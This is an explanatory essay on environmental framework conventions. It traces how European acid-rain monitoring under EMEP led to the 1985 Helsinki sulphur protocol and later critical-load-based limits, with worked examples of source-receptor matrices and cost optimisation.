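# Framework conventions that moved from monitoring to binding limits, and what they suggest for AI

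## What a framework convention is and how it comes to set limits

A framework convention is a binding treaty in which states agree on an aim, accept general duties and set up standing bodies, but leave specific rules to later agreements. Governments have used the form mainly for environmental problems. Three examples deal with the atmosphere: the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (which covers Europe and North America), the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, and the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Each committed its members to study a problem and share information about it, but none required any country to cut its pollution by a stated amount. Later agreements set numerical limits on sulphur in 1985, ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987 and developed countries' greenhouse gases in 1997.

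The ozone, air pollution and climate treaties all moved from measurement to limits, but their results differed widely. Every country has ratified the ozone treaties, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) describes the ozone layer as healing, with recovery expected around the middle of the century. In the region covered by the air pollution convention, sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 70 per cent from their 1990 level, though the treaty did not necessarily cause the fall. That figure comes from the *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the convention. Global greenhouse gas emissions kept rising, and in 2015 the climate negotiators went back to targets that each country chooses for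 itself. It is also unclear how far measurement led to the limits rather than merely preceding them.

### Aims, duties and standing bodies

International law has no official definition of a framework convention and no fixed model for one, as Matz-Lück (2009) notes in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*. She finds that such treaties share some features: they state the objectives of the whole arrangement, make broad commitments, and create a general system of governance. Detailed rules and specific targets go into other agreements, which states may conclude at the same time or later. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, build on her work and centre their definition on a two-step process, in which obligations start out underspecified and protocols specify them later. Such a protocol is a separate treaty made under the convention, and it binds only the states that ratify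 it.

The Vienna Convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), has all of these parts in a short text. Its aim is to protect human health and the environment from the effects of human changes to the ozone layer. Governments' general duties include researching atmospheric chemistry and substitute substances, systematically observing the ozone layer, and regularly reporting what they have done to carry out the treaty. The main standing body is a conference of the parties, a recurring meeting of all member governments that reviews the science and can adopt protocols and amendments. A secretariat, the permanent office that serves the treaty, organises the meetings and circulates the reports. The air pollution convention has the same machinery, with an Executive Body that meets at least once a year in place of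 the conference.

A party is a state or regional organisation, such as the European Union, that has accepted a treaty in force as binding on itself. Signing is usually not enough. A government must then ratify the treaty under its own domestic procedures, and the treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. The air pollution convention needed 24. Thirty-two governments and the European Community signed it in November 1979, and it entered into force in March 1983. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, notes that states tend to begin negotiating the next set of rules while governments are still ratifying the framework. They concluded the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force.

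### Binding duties without numbers

A framework convention's broad commitments legally bind the parties from entry into force, as Villalobos and Maas stress, even while they remain vague. The three atmospheric conventions had such commitments but lacked numerical limits.

The wording left governments a lot of room. Parties to the air pollution convention "shall endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent" air pollution. A government that tried and failed would have met this duty, and it would be hard to prove that a government had not tried. A footnote states that the treaty contains no rule on state liability for damage. The Vienna Convention goes somewhat further. It obliges parties to adopt measures against certain activities, but only in line with their means and capabilities, and only "should it be found" that the activities cause harm or are likely to. The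 procedural duties are firmer. A party to the Vienna Convention that never submitted a report would plainly be in breach.

A binding limit is a legal duty to keep a measured quantity below a stated level or to cut it by a stated amount. Negotiators have to agree on what to count, over what period, and usually against what baseline (the year or level from which the cut is measured). The UNFCCC's *Review of relevant conventions and other legal instruments* (1996), a secretariat note for the negotiators of what became the Kyoto Protocol, collects examples. The 1985 sulphur protocol to the air pollution convention required each party to cut its annual emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals rather than their emission, originally against a 1986 baseline.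 A later protocol, on nitrogen oxides, let each state pick an earlier baseline year under certain conditions. All of these rules need figures for the baseline year, so some reporting has to exist before a limit of this kind can work.

### One detailed treaty or two steps

The older alternative is a single treaty that regulates its subject so fully that no further decisions are needed. Gehring calls this a "complete contract", a term from economics. It suits environmental problems badly because industry changes, substitutes appear, and states often have to write the first rules before anyone understands the problem well. Two conservation treaties, one for the Americas in 1940 and one for Africa in 1968, created no standing bodies of their own, and lawyers came to describe them as "sleeping treaties". A permanent conference and secretariat allow states to take up a question again without convening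 a new diplomatic conference each time.

Some conventions have intermediate designs. Several from the early 1970s put their core duties in the main text and the details in annexes that the parties could change more easily, as the treaty on trade in endangered species does with its lists of animals and plants. Others are hybrids, such as the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which regulated shipments in detail from the start and left only the question of liability to a later protocol. The three atmospheric conventions, by contrast, lacked the central part because governments could not agree on cuts.

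Gehring argues that the two-step method changes the later bargaining. The convention has already defined the problem and settled who takes part, so a protocol can be short. Reluctant governments also face the same demands at every meeting, along with new scientific findings they have to answer. Matz-Lück, however, writes that framework conventions and protocols fall under the ordinary law of treaties and are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. The two positions are compatible, because standing bodies may well put pressure on a government, but it still has to consent, and how it does so depends on the legal route.

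### The legal routes to a limit

Parties to a framework convention can add a limit by protocol, by amendment or, in one unusual case, by adjustment. They can also use annexes for technical matters. The ozone treaties contain all four. The rules below come from the Centre for International Law text, except those on adjustments, which come from Gehring.

| Route | How the parties adopt it | Whom it binds |
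|---|---|---|
| Protocol | A meeting of the conference of the parties adopts the text, which the secretariat must circulate at least six months ahead | Only the parties to the convention that ratify it, after its entry into force |
| Amendment | By consensus if possible; failing that, by three-quarters of the votes for the convention or two-thirds for a protocol | Only the parties that accept it, once three-quarters of the convention's parties or two-thirds of the protocol's have done so, unless the protocol sets another threshold |
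| Annex | By the same votes as an amendment | Every party that does not object within six months |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol only) | By consensus if possible; failing that, by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries | Every party, including any that voted against it, after six months |

A protocol lets willing states go ahead, but it also lets a government stay in the convention for decades, attending meetings and sending in data, without ever accepting a limit. Even willing states take time to ratify. The air pollution convention's protocol on volatile organic compounds, the vapours given off by solvents and fuels, dates from November 1991 but entered into force only in September 1997. According to the UNFCCC note, treaty law does not distinguish between conventions and protocols, and some "protocols", such as the 1967 one on refugees,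 are open to states outside the original treaty.

Amendments leave different parties with different duties. According to Gehring, 175 of the Montreal Protocol's 188 parties had accepted the 1990 amendment as of November 2004, while 164 had accepted the 1992 amendment, 121 the 1997 amendment and 84 the 1999 amendment. When parties have accepted different versions, it becomes hard to say what they owe one another.

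Adjustment removes this problem because it needs no ratification. But it applies only to substances that the Montreal Protocol already controls, so a limit on a new chemical still needs an amendment. Gehring, writing in 2007, knew of no other treaty system that had copied it, and the parties had adopted every adjustment up to then by consensus. In his account, governments accepted the procedure because negotiators knew the chemicals well and could see that their use was coming to an end. If he is right, governments gave up their veto when they thought they had little left to lose by doing so.

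An annex binds every party that does not object, so it can take effect quickly, but the Vienna Convention confines annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. Conferences of the parties have occasionally set numerical limits by decision alone. The parties to the endangered species treaty introduced export quotas for products such as ivory this way, without express power to do so. Gehring calls the legal status of such decisions ambiguous and disputed, but thinks it matters little in practice as long as the members intend to honour them.

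### Monitoring, reporting and verification

Monitoring, reporting and verification are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose power stations in one country burn coal, and some of the sulphur falls as acid rain on a neighbour's lakes. Monitoring means measuring the pollution itself. Stations collect and analyse rain, and computer models estimate where the wind carried the sulphur from. Reporting is the first country's government giving its own account, for instance that its power stations emitted 900,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide that year. Verification means checking this account against evidence that the government does not control. If the neighbour's rain contains far more sulphur than 900,000 tonnes could explain, either the report or the model is wrong.

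The 1979 convention provided for a good deal of monitoring and reporting but much less verification. It built on EMEP, an existing European network for measuring and modelling air pollutants that travel long distances. The treaty text in the UNECE handbook calls for exchanges of data on emissions, or on the amounts of pollution crossing borders, starting with sulphur dioxide. But each country has jurisdiction over the monitoring stations on its own soil, so a government oversees those instruments as well as writing its own report. Outside evidence has to come from stations across the border and from the models, which are only partly independent because they use the emission figures that governments supply. The parties only called it desirable to use the network "for control and surveillance purposes".

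Commercial secrecy also limits what parties can learn about each other. Under the Vienna Convention, a body that receives confidential information from a party must combine it with other data before sharing it with the other parties. This protects companies but makes a single country's figures harder to check.

### What monitoring might contribute

Monitoring could help to bring about limits in at least four ways. Most obviously, it reveals harm. Gehring argues that politicians will not accept costly duties until they have reliable information about how serious a problem is, and that joint assessment lets the political process start before they have it. In the Vienna Convention the link is also legal, since the duty to control an activity depends on a finding of actual or likely harm. But the finding need not come from the treaty's own programme. Scientists had warned about ozone loss in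 the 1970s, years before the convention existed.

Measurement can also show who causes the harm. The air pollution convention covers pollution that has travelled so far that nobody can generally single out the contribution of individual sources, but monitoring and modelling can still estimate how much comes from each country. Gehring argues that a country finds it harder to reject strict measures once an assessment by an accepted method has shown it to be a net exporter of pollution. But such a finding could also make a government less willing to act, because if most of its sulphur falls abroad, its own citizens would gain little from paying to remove it.

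A third contribution concerns compliance. Cutting pollution costs money, and a state that cheats still benefits from the cleaner air. Governments may therefore refuse a limit they would otherwise accept if they don't expect to find out whether others are keeping to it. The distinction between reporting and verification is important here, because a state that cheats can also file a false report.

The last possibility is that officials and scientists who meet every year to compare methods come to trust one another's figures. Gehring observes that findings examined by multinational teams of experts carry more weight in a negotiation than data from any single country, and that these experts often include industry and non-governmental scientists. This trust is difficult to observe from outside, and an observer could easily credit it with an agreement it did not cause.

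Another possible explanation for the whole sequence is that the states that agree to monitor a problem together are the ones already willing to act on it. In that case, their willingness would explain both the monitoring and the later limit, and the limit might have come just as soon without the years of measurement. Gehring, who broadly favours the step-by-step method, names George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom (2000) and Lawrence Susskind (1994) as critics of the idea that treaties without substantive duties grow into stricter ones.

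Both of these explanations predict that monitoring comes first, so the order of events cannot show which is right. The behaviour of reluctant governments is better evidence. If a government opposed a limit, saw the shared data and then changed its position, and nothing else had changed, the monitoring probably mattered. If it accepted only a cut it had already planned, the limit had little depth, meaning that it did not make the state do much more than it would have done without the treaty.

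## Air pollution: how European monitoring preceded the first sulphur limit, 1972–1985

European governments spent more than a decade measuring how far sulphur travels before they agreed to limit emissions. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms acids in the air and can come down hundreds of kilometres away, in rain and snow or as dry particles. Eleven Western countries began a joint study in 1972. A permanent monitoring network covering Eastern and Western Europe followed in 1977, and governments signed the framework convention in 1979. They agreed on the first limit in 1985, after West Germany, which had opposed even a convention, found damage in its own forests.

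### Acid rain and the OECD study

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that rain and lakes were becoming more acidic, and he blamed Europe's growing sulphur emissions. His evidence came largely from networks that other scientists had set up for a different purpose. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes how Hans Egnér, also Swedish, began sampling rain in 1947 to learn how far it fertilised crops, and how the network spread to other European countries from 1954. The data that revealed acid rain therefore existed before any government saw it as a problem.

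Within weeks Sweden raised the matter at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were Western industrial countries. Most delegates to its air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. According to Grennfelt and colleagues, the Swedish delegate Göran Persson persuaded them only when he pointed out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Sweden then prepared a case study for the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm, with a first estimate of how much of the sulphur falling on Sweden came from abroad.

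The OECD study ran from 1972 to 1977. The Norwegian Institute for Air Research (NILU) coordinated it under Brynjulf Ottar, who had previously led Norwegian defence research on how war gases disperse (Hov and Grennfelt, 2025, *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy*). The participants compiled emission inventories, measured sulphur in air and rain, and modelled how it moved. A parallel Nordic programme took measurements from aircraft, used reaction chambers to study how sulphur dioxide changes in the air, and ran tracer experiments over distances of 500 to 1,000 kilometres.

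The scientists used the models to draw up tables of how much pollution passed between countries, which became known as "blame matrices". Their 1977 report concluded that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in every country studied. Some governments still doubted the amounts, but according to NILU, the findings meant that a country acting alone could do very little about its acid rain.

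### An agreement across the Cold War divide

The study covered only Western Europe, but sulphur also blew in from the Eastern bloc. UNECE, which hosts the convention, had members in both blocs. In 1975, during a thaw in the Cold War, the Helsinki conference on security and cooperation called for a European programme to monitor long-range air pollution, starting with sulphur dioxide. Experts planned the programme during 1976, and the steering body of what became EMEP first met in August 1977. Monitoring was therefore under way before serious negotiations on the convention began.

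*Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) includes recollections from several negotiators, who disagree about why those negotiations succeeded. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official who later chaired the convention's Executive Body, describes a mixture of diplomacy and self-interest. Moscow wanted a high-level conference on the environment, which several Western governments dismissed as propaganda. Soviet scientists had also estimated that the European part of the country received several times more acid deposition from abroad than it sent west, and that this cost farming more than $150 million a year. In 1978 the Soviet Union and Norway agreed to work together. Norway would propose a convention and bring in the other Nordic countries, and Moscow would bring in its allies.

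Britain, France and West Germany opposed the idea, and the British delegation doubted that acid rain crossed borders at all. Sokolovsky recalls that EMEP's preliminary results, at the end of 1978, left the British cornered. If he is right, shared monitoring changed the course of the negotiation. But his memory is not wholly reliable. He recalls the Green party attacking the West German government in the Bundestag during these talks, although the Greens did not win seats there until 1983.

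Lars Björkbom, a Swedish diplomat, puts much less weight on science. In his account, both blocs needed a harmless subject to keep talking about, because cooperation on arms control, human rights and the economy had stalled. Norway and Sweden proposed long-range air pollution, and nobody had a major alternative. Most governments on both sides then made sure the treaty would demand little of them. Both accounts can be true, since the EMEP results may have made the problem harder to deny without making anyone more willing to pay to cut emissions.

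The Nordic countries asked for emission cuts but failed to get even a "standstill" (Wetstone and Rosencranz, *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, 1983). The Dutch official Willem Kakebeeke remembers that most Western governments did not believe the East would carry out a firm commitment. Several also insisted on leaving out any article about future protocols, because they did not want to widen the treaty later. The parties went on to adopt eight protocols anyway.

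### What the 1979 text required

The convention's general duty, that parties "shall endeavour" to reduce air pollution "as far as possible", set no amounts or dates. Article 6 calls for each party to develop control measures, but these need only be "compatible with balanced development" and use the best technology that is "economically feasible". Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, describes this loose framework as a concession to keep the polluting states in the convention, since they had firmly opposed sulphur targets.

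The articles on monitoring are far more detailed. Under Article 8, parties "shall" exchange available data on emissions, "starting with sulphur dioxide, coming from grid-units of agreed size", as well as weather data, control technologies, projected costs and evidence of damage. Article 9 calls for comparable measuring methods and requires that the models be open to periodic review. But the treaty text in the UNECE handbook is softer than this detail suggests, because much of Article 9 lists things that the parties "agree to emphasize", and it leaves the size of the grid and the reporting periods for later.

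The grid was a serious obstacle because a map of sulphur emissions would also show where heavy industry was, which the Soviet Union treated as a military secret. Soviet experts offered to report the national total and the calculated amount of pollution crossing the country's western border. Article 8 therefore allows parties to exchange data on either emissions by grid square or "fluxes", meaning the flow of pollution across frontiers. At a meeting in Oslo in November 1978, the Soviet delegate explained that a centre in Moscow would calculate the flow for each 150-kilometre stretch of border, at intervals of six hours or less. The compromise brought the Soviet Union in, but it made Soviet figures harder to verify because other governments would get the results without the emission map used to calculate them.

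### How EMEP works

EMEP combines governments' own figures with weather records, a computer model and measurements from a network of stations. The method has five steps.

1. Each government estimates how much sulphur dioxide its power stations, factories and heating systems emitted, and divides the total among the squares of a map grid.
2. Meteorologists supply the winds and rainfall for the same period.
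3. A transport model moves the sulphur with the wind. On the way it converts some of the sulphur dioxide into sulphate and takes sulphur out of the air as it settles on the ground or rain washes it down.
4. Scientists compare the model's results with samples of air and rain from the monitoring stations. A large mismatch could mean that the emission figures, the weather data, the model or the laboratory work is wrong.
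5. The modellers keep separate accounts of each country's sulphur and add up where it lands. The result is a source-receptor matrix, a table estimating how much of each country's pollution falls on every other country.

A rain sample shows how much sulphur came down but not who emitted it. That attribution comes from the model, and the stations are essential for checking it. Originally, a centre at NILU handled the chemistry, and centres in Oslo and Moscow handled the modelling. According to Toni Schneider and Jürgen Schneider, writing in Sliggers and Kakebeeke, the early reports suffered because national laboratories sent in their results late or incomplete. The results became more comparable after the laboratories ran rigorous tests against one another. Experts from the chemical centre also visited stations, though some Eastern bloc governments were slow to let them in. Many governments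 had reservations about the matrix and accepted it only after long discussion.

To see why the matrix matters in a negotiation, suppose that countries A, B and C emit 100, 40 and 20 units of sulphur a year, and that all of it lands within the three countries.

| Emitted by | Lands on A | Lands on B | Lands on C | Total emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
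| C | 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Total received | 37 | 78 | 45 | 160 |

B receives 78 units of deposition, of which 53 come from abroad. If deposition falls in proportion to emissions, a 30 per cent cut by B alone would reduce the 25 units it deposits on itself by 7.5, bringing its total to 70.5. The same percentage cut by A alone would reduce the 50 units it sends to B by 15, twice as much, bringing B's total to 63.

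B's own cuts still help it. B removes 12 units to gain 7.5, whereas A must remove 30 to spare B 15, so each unit B removes does more for B. A's cut helps B more in total because A emits so much.

A has much less reason to want a treaty. Only 7 of the 37 units it receives come from abroad, so if both its neighbours cut their emissions by 30 per cent, A would receive 2.1 fewer units. If A made the same cut, it would pay to remove 30 units, 21 of which would otherwise have landed on B and C.

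Britain was in roughly A's position, and the Scandinavian countries were in B's. Wetstone and Rosencranz, drawing partly on EMEP's early results, reported that more than 60 per cent of the sulphur falling on Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands came from other countries. Britain contributed more of Norway's acid deposition than Norway did. Because the prevailing winds were westerly, little pollution blew back to Britain.

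Real matrices also account for sulphur that falls in the sea or that modellers cannot assign to a country. EMEP's matrix for 2000, which Sliggers and Kakebeeke reproduce, shows about 74,300 tonnes of sulphur falling on Norway, of which Norway emitted 3,700 and the United Kingdom 13,300. The United Kingdom emitted 582,500 tonnes that year, and more of it fell in the North Sea than on the United Kingdom.

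### The 1984 protocol on paying for EMEP

The first protocol under the convention dealt with funding for EMEP. The 1979 text had made no provision for this, and the network relied on voluntary contributions from governments and a grant from the United Nations Environment Programme. The grant was to end in 1984, and even with it the network could not carry out its full work programme.

On 28 September 1984 governments therefore adopted a protocol that made annual contributions compulsory for the parties within the area EMEP covers. The United States and Canada lie outside that area, so their payments remained voluntary. The contributions fund the international centres, while each country pays for its own stations. An annex sets each party's share, and the Executive Body can change the annex only by consensus.

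At least 19 states or organisations in the EMEP area, together accounting for more than 40 per cent of the United Nations' assessed budget, had to ratify the protocol before it could take effect. The protocol, which bound governments to pay for the network that tracked sulphur, entered into force on 28 January 1988, nearly five months after the sulphur limit did.

### West Germany changes its position

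West Germany had opposed a convention in 1978. It had little reason to support one, since the damage seemed confined to Scandinavia. Dieter Jost, a West German delegate at the time, recalls in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that governments thought it too expensive to save Scandinavian fish, and that signing the convention did not convince many of them otherwise.

In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was threatening Europe's forests. He had concluded from long-term experiments in the Solling hills that pollution was changing soil chemistry and releasing aluminium. News magazines took up the story, and *Waldsterben*, or forest dieback, became a major political issue. The German government announced its new position at a conference on acidification in Stockholm in June 1982. Jost stresses that the green movement influenced all the parties, even though the Greens did not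 yet have seats in the federal parliament.

The evidence that acid deposition was damaging trees was weaker than the evidence that sulphur crossed borders. Grennfelt and colleagues describe many of the reports of damage as exaggerated. Surveys did find thinning tree crowns, but scientists struggled to establish that acid deposition was the cause, or the only one. West Germany kept its policy for five years after it had the OECD's findings, then reversed it because of a less certain claim about its own trees.

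Technology also made the change easier. Japan was already using flue gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from a power station's exhaust, and West Germany could import an improved version of a technique its own engineers had first developed. The process removed 80 to 95 per cent of a coal-fired plant's sulphur dioxide, so the government could promise a large cut without giving up coal.

### The 30 per cent club and the Helsinki Protocol

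When the Executive Body first met, in June 1983, Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that every party cut its sulphur emissions to 30 per cent below the 1980 level by 1993. Austria, Switzerland and West Germany presented a strategy of their own, but the parties could not agree on a number. Norway then promised to make the cut whatever others did, mainly as a gesture to persuade them. Norway's environment ministry had estimated that cutting the country's emissions by a quarter would change the acidity of its rain by at most 0.02 on the pH scale, and some Norwegian industrialists called such measures tokenism.

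In March 1984 Canada invited ministers from nine West European countries to Ottawa, where all ten countries committed to the 30 per cent cut and became known as the 30 per cent club. Kakebeeke's list of the nine includes Britain and leaves out Finland, almost certainly by mistake, since Britain had opposed the target from the beginning.

West Germany then held a larger conference in Munich in June, which the Eastern bloc attended. Jost remembers ministers' advisers using a simple calculation to settle on the 30 per cent figure in an afternoon and evening. Most countries would cut their national emissions by about that much if they fitted desulphurisation equipment to all their power stations. The figure was based on what the technology could do, and nobody had worked out how much sulphur lakes or forests could tolerate.

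The Soviet Union backed the target in Munich, provided that countries could apply it to fluxes instead of emissions. The Executive Body set up a working group in September, which finished a draft in about six months. Governments signed the protocol in Helsinki on 8 July 1985. It entered into force on 2 September 1987, after 16 ratifications.

The protocol kept the 30 per cent cut, the 1993 deadline and the choice between cutting emissions and cutting fluxes across borders. A state that joined after 1990 could have until 1995. Each party must report its emissions every year and explain how it calculated them. The protocol also gave the monitoring programme, EMEP, a formal role in applying the limit. Before each annual meeting, EMEP must supply its own calculations of how much sulphur crossed borders and where it fell. The option of cutting fluxes weakened the rule somewhat, because the amount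 crossing a border depends on the wind as well as on what a country emits.

The negotiators' accounts give the number of signatures as either 19 or 21. According to Byrne, the states that stayed out included the United Kingdom, the United States, Poland, Spain and Yugoslavia. British and American delegates argued that science did not justify a 30 per cent cut, and Björkbom, who supported the target, concedes that they were correct. Britain also had domestic reasons to refuse, since coal supplied about three-quarters of its electricity and officials did not regard acidification as a serious problem at home. The 1980 baseline gave Britain no credit for the 24 per cent fall in its emissions since 1970, but it also gave Sweden none for even larger cuts over a similar period.

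The United States had begun a ten-year research programme on acid rain and was discussing cross-border pollution separately with Canada. Poland's reasons are less well documented. According to Sokolovsky, Polish delegates had resisted firm commitments during the convention talks because they did not know whether they could reduce emissions.

### Public comparison or German politics

Levy (1993), in *European acid rain*, argues that public comparison moved governments. Once some had pledged a cut, everyone could see which others had not, and those governments came under pressure to follow. He called this "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that display the running totals of bets at a racecourse. The rival explanation is that alarm over the forests changed policy in West Germany, one of Western Europe's two largest polluters, and that its support made a limit possible.

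The order of events favours the second explanation in West Germany's case. Its government changed position in 1982, a year before the Nordic countries proposed the 30 per cent cut and nearly two years before the club existed, so there was not yet a list of pledges on which West Germany could look bad. Published comparisons of who polluted whom had included West Germany since 1977, but they had not been enough to change its position.

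Levy's argument fits the following year better. Ten countries had made the pledge in March 1984, and about twice as many signed the protocol 16 months later. Kakebeeke recalls that the Netherlands had to prove it could achieve the pledged cut before Canada would invite it to Ottawa. Until then, the Netherlands had often insisted that its reductions before 1980 should count. The Soviet Union complained that it had not been invited, which suggests that governments valued membership in the club. Byrne also credits the club with shaming uncooperative states and shaping the protocol.

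But the pledge required little extra of the Soviet Union, the most important of the newcomers. Its planners already intended to replace coal and oil with natural gas, and expected this to cut sulphur dioxide emissions in the European part of the country by at least 43 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Björkbom suspects that Moscow also wanted to divide the Western alliance. The United States was deploying new nuclear missiles in West Germany against strong public opposition, and by siding with the Nordic countries on acid rain Moscow could appeal to the same public. Sokolovsky mentions only the fuel plans. Public comparison may explain why the Soviet Union signed, but on either account it did not produce the plan to cut emissions.

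Comparison also failed to persuade the governments that had most to lose. Britain, the largest foreign source of acid deposition in both Norway and Sweden, stayed out of the club. In both Britain and the United States, the decisive change came from within the country. Björkbom dates Britain's change of mind to 1986, when, by his account, the government defeated the coal miners' union and became free to restructure the energy industry. The United States adopted its own sulphur limits in a domestic law in 1990.

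A later pledge gives some idea of what public commitments can do without such a change. Byrne reports that twelve governments pledged in 1988 to cut nitrogen oxides by 30 per cent, and that only three had done so by 1998. Every party to the sulphur protocol met its target, though not necessarily because of the protocol. Byrne suggests that the results differed because Scandinavian governments led the sulphur declaration, while campaign groups were the main force behind the nitrogen oxides declaration. Another likely reason is that many governments already had plans that would reduce sulphur.

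German domestic politics therefore better explains why a limit became possible. Public comparison probably brought more signatures, and sooner, from governments that could meet the target without much difficulty. This judgement rests heavily on participants' memories some twenty years later, and Björkbom notes that nobody has revealed what the major powers said to each other in Munich.

EMEP may still have influenced what West Germany asked for. About half of the sulphur falling on the country came from abroad, so to protect its forests it needed its neighbours to cut emissions too. Jost, however, attributes the change to the forests, pressure from the green movement and the new equipment, and does not mention the EMEP figures.

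## Air pollution: limits based on measured damage, and whether they cut emissions

The 1985 sulphur protocol required the same percentage cut from every party, regardless of where its pollution fell or what the cut would cost. Sulphur that lands on chalky soil does little harm, because the chalk neutralises the acid, but the same amount can kill the fish in a lake on granite. Costs also vary, because a country whose power stations lack desulphurisation equipment can remove its first tonnes cheaply, while a country that has already installed the equipment has only expensive options left. Under a uniform cut, governments spend money where it protects little and leave cheap, useful cuts undone elsewhere.

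From 1988 the parties moved towards limits based on how much pollution each area could tolerate. Before 1985, measurements had helped to show that sulphur crossed borders, but the protocol took the size of its cut from what the 30 per cent club had already pledged, not from those measurements. Under the new approach, monitoring also helped to set each country's limit, which was calculated using deposition data and maps of sensitive ecosystems.

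### From critical loads to national limits

A critical load is the amount of pollution an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol (reproduced on InforMEA, the United Nations treaty portal) defines it in terms of "specified sensitive elements of the environment" and "present knowledge". Each critical load is therefore set for something specific, such as the trees in a forest or the fish in a lake, and scientists can revise it. The parties use critical loads for acid and for nitrogen, which over-fertilises land and water. For pollutants that do their damage directly from the air, such as ozone, they use critical levels, the concentrations above which harm may occur.

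Scientists estimate critical loads for soils and waters and map them on a grid. EMEP's transport model estimates the deposition in each square. The amount by which deposition exceeds the critical load is called the exceedance, or gap. For the 1994 sulphur protocol, according to Byrne, the calculation left out the most sensitive 5 per cent of each square because protecting it would have cost too much.

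A second type of model then calculates how much each country should cut. The best known was RAINS, developed at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. It combined the map with estimates of what each country would pay for successive cuts to find the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a chosen target. Its successor, GAINS, also covers fine particles and greenhouse gases.

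In symbols, suppose country j emits Eⱼ and cuts rⱼ at a cost of Cⱼ(rⱼ), and that aᵢⱼ is the share of its emissions that lands on area i. These shares come from the source-receptor matrix. The model looks for the cuts that

minimise Σⱼ Cⱼ(rⱼ), subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(Eⱼ − rⱼ) ≤ Tᵢ for every area i,

where Tᵢ is the deposition that the target allows. Full protection would set Tᵢ at the critical load, Lᵢ. Where this is too expensive, governments can choose to close only a share g of the gap between present deposition, Dᵢ, and the critical load. The target for an area with a gap is then Tᵢ = Dᵢ − g(Dᵢ − Lᵢ).

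### An example with two countries

Country X emits 100 units of sulphur a year. Of these, 40 fall on X, 50 on its neighbour Y and 10 in the sea. Y emits 50 units, of which 5 fall on X, 30 on Y and 15 in the sea. X therefore receives 45 units, which is within its critical load of 60. Y receives 80, twice its critical load of 40. The two governments agree to close 60 per cent of this 40-unit gap, which means reducing deposition on Y by 24 units.

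X can remove its first 36 units of emissions for €1 million each, and further units for €5 million each. Y can remove its first 10 for €2 million each, and further units for €6 million each. Half of X's emissions land on Y, so X has to remove two units to spare Y one, which costs €2 million at the lower price. Since 60 per cent of Y's emissions land in Y, its cheapest cuts cost about €3.3 million per unit spared. The expensive measures in either country cost €10 million per unit spared. The model takes the cheapest options first until Y is spared 24 units.

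| | Both countries cut 30 per cent | Cheapest set of cuts |
|---|---|---|
| X removes | 30 units for €30 million | 36 units for €36 million |
| Y removes | 15 units for €50 million | 10 units for €20 million |
| Fall in deposition on Y | 24 units | 24 units |
| Total cost | €80 million | €56 million |

The cheapest set of measures protects Y just as well and saves €24 million. Closing the remaining 40 per cent of the gap would use only the expensive measures and cost another €160 million, nearly three times as much as the first 60 per cent. This explains why a government might accept critical loads in principle but refuse to meet them in full.

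The model's plan, the cheapest for the region, costs X €6 million more than the uniform cut, although X's own soils were never at risk. It saves Y €30 million. If Y paid X between €6 million and €30 million, both would be better off than under the uniform cut.

The same difficulty arose in 1994. RAINS showed that large cuts in Poland would be the most cost-effective, and Poland's ceiling for 2010 required it to cut emissions by about 66 per cent. But the Polish economy was weak after the end of communism, and the parties had no fund for sharing the costs. Byrne questions whether the targets were fair and notes that many highly polluting countries in Eastern Europe chose not to participate.

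Byrne reports that negotiators respected the models partly because scientists and policy makers had worked closely on them, and because there were three to compare. They still treated the results as a starting point, and cited cost when they settled on closing 60 per cent of the gap. Governments have to decide how much protection they want to pay for, though a model can find the cheapest way to reach a given level.

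### The protocols after 1985

The convention gained six more protocols after 1985, along with several amendments. UNECE gives the dates on which the original protocols entered into force.

| Protocol | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides, 1988 | 1991 | Hold emissions, or the flow across borders, at the 1987 level by the end of 1994 |
| Volatile organic compounds, 1991 | 1997 | For most parties, cut emissions by at least 30 per cent by 1999, from a baseline year between 1984 and 1990 |
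| Second sulphur protocol, 1994 | 1998 | Keep within a separate ceiling for each country, with deadlines from 2000 to 2010 |
| Persistent organic pollutants, 1998 | 2003 | Ban or restrict listed chemicals and reduce unintended releases, such as dioxins from burning waste |
| Heavy metals, 1998 | 2003 | Bring emissions of lead, cadmium and mercury below the level of a baseline year, normally 1990 |
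| Gothenburg Protocol, 1999 | 2005 | Keep within national ceilings for sulphur, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and ammonia by 2010 |
| Gothenburg amendments, 2012 | 2019 | Meet new national commitments for 2020, with fine particles added |

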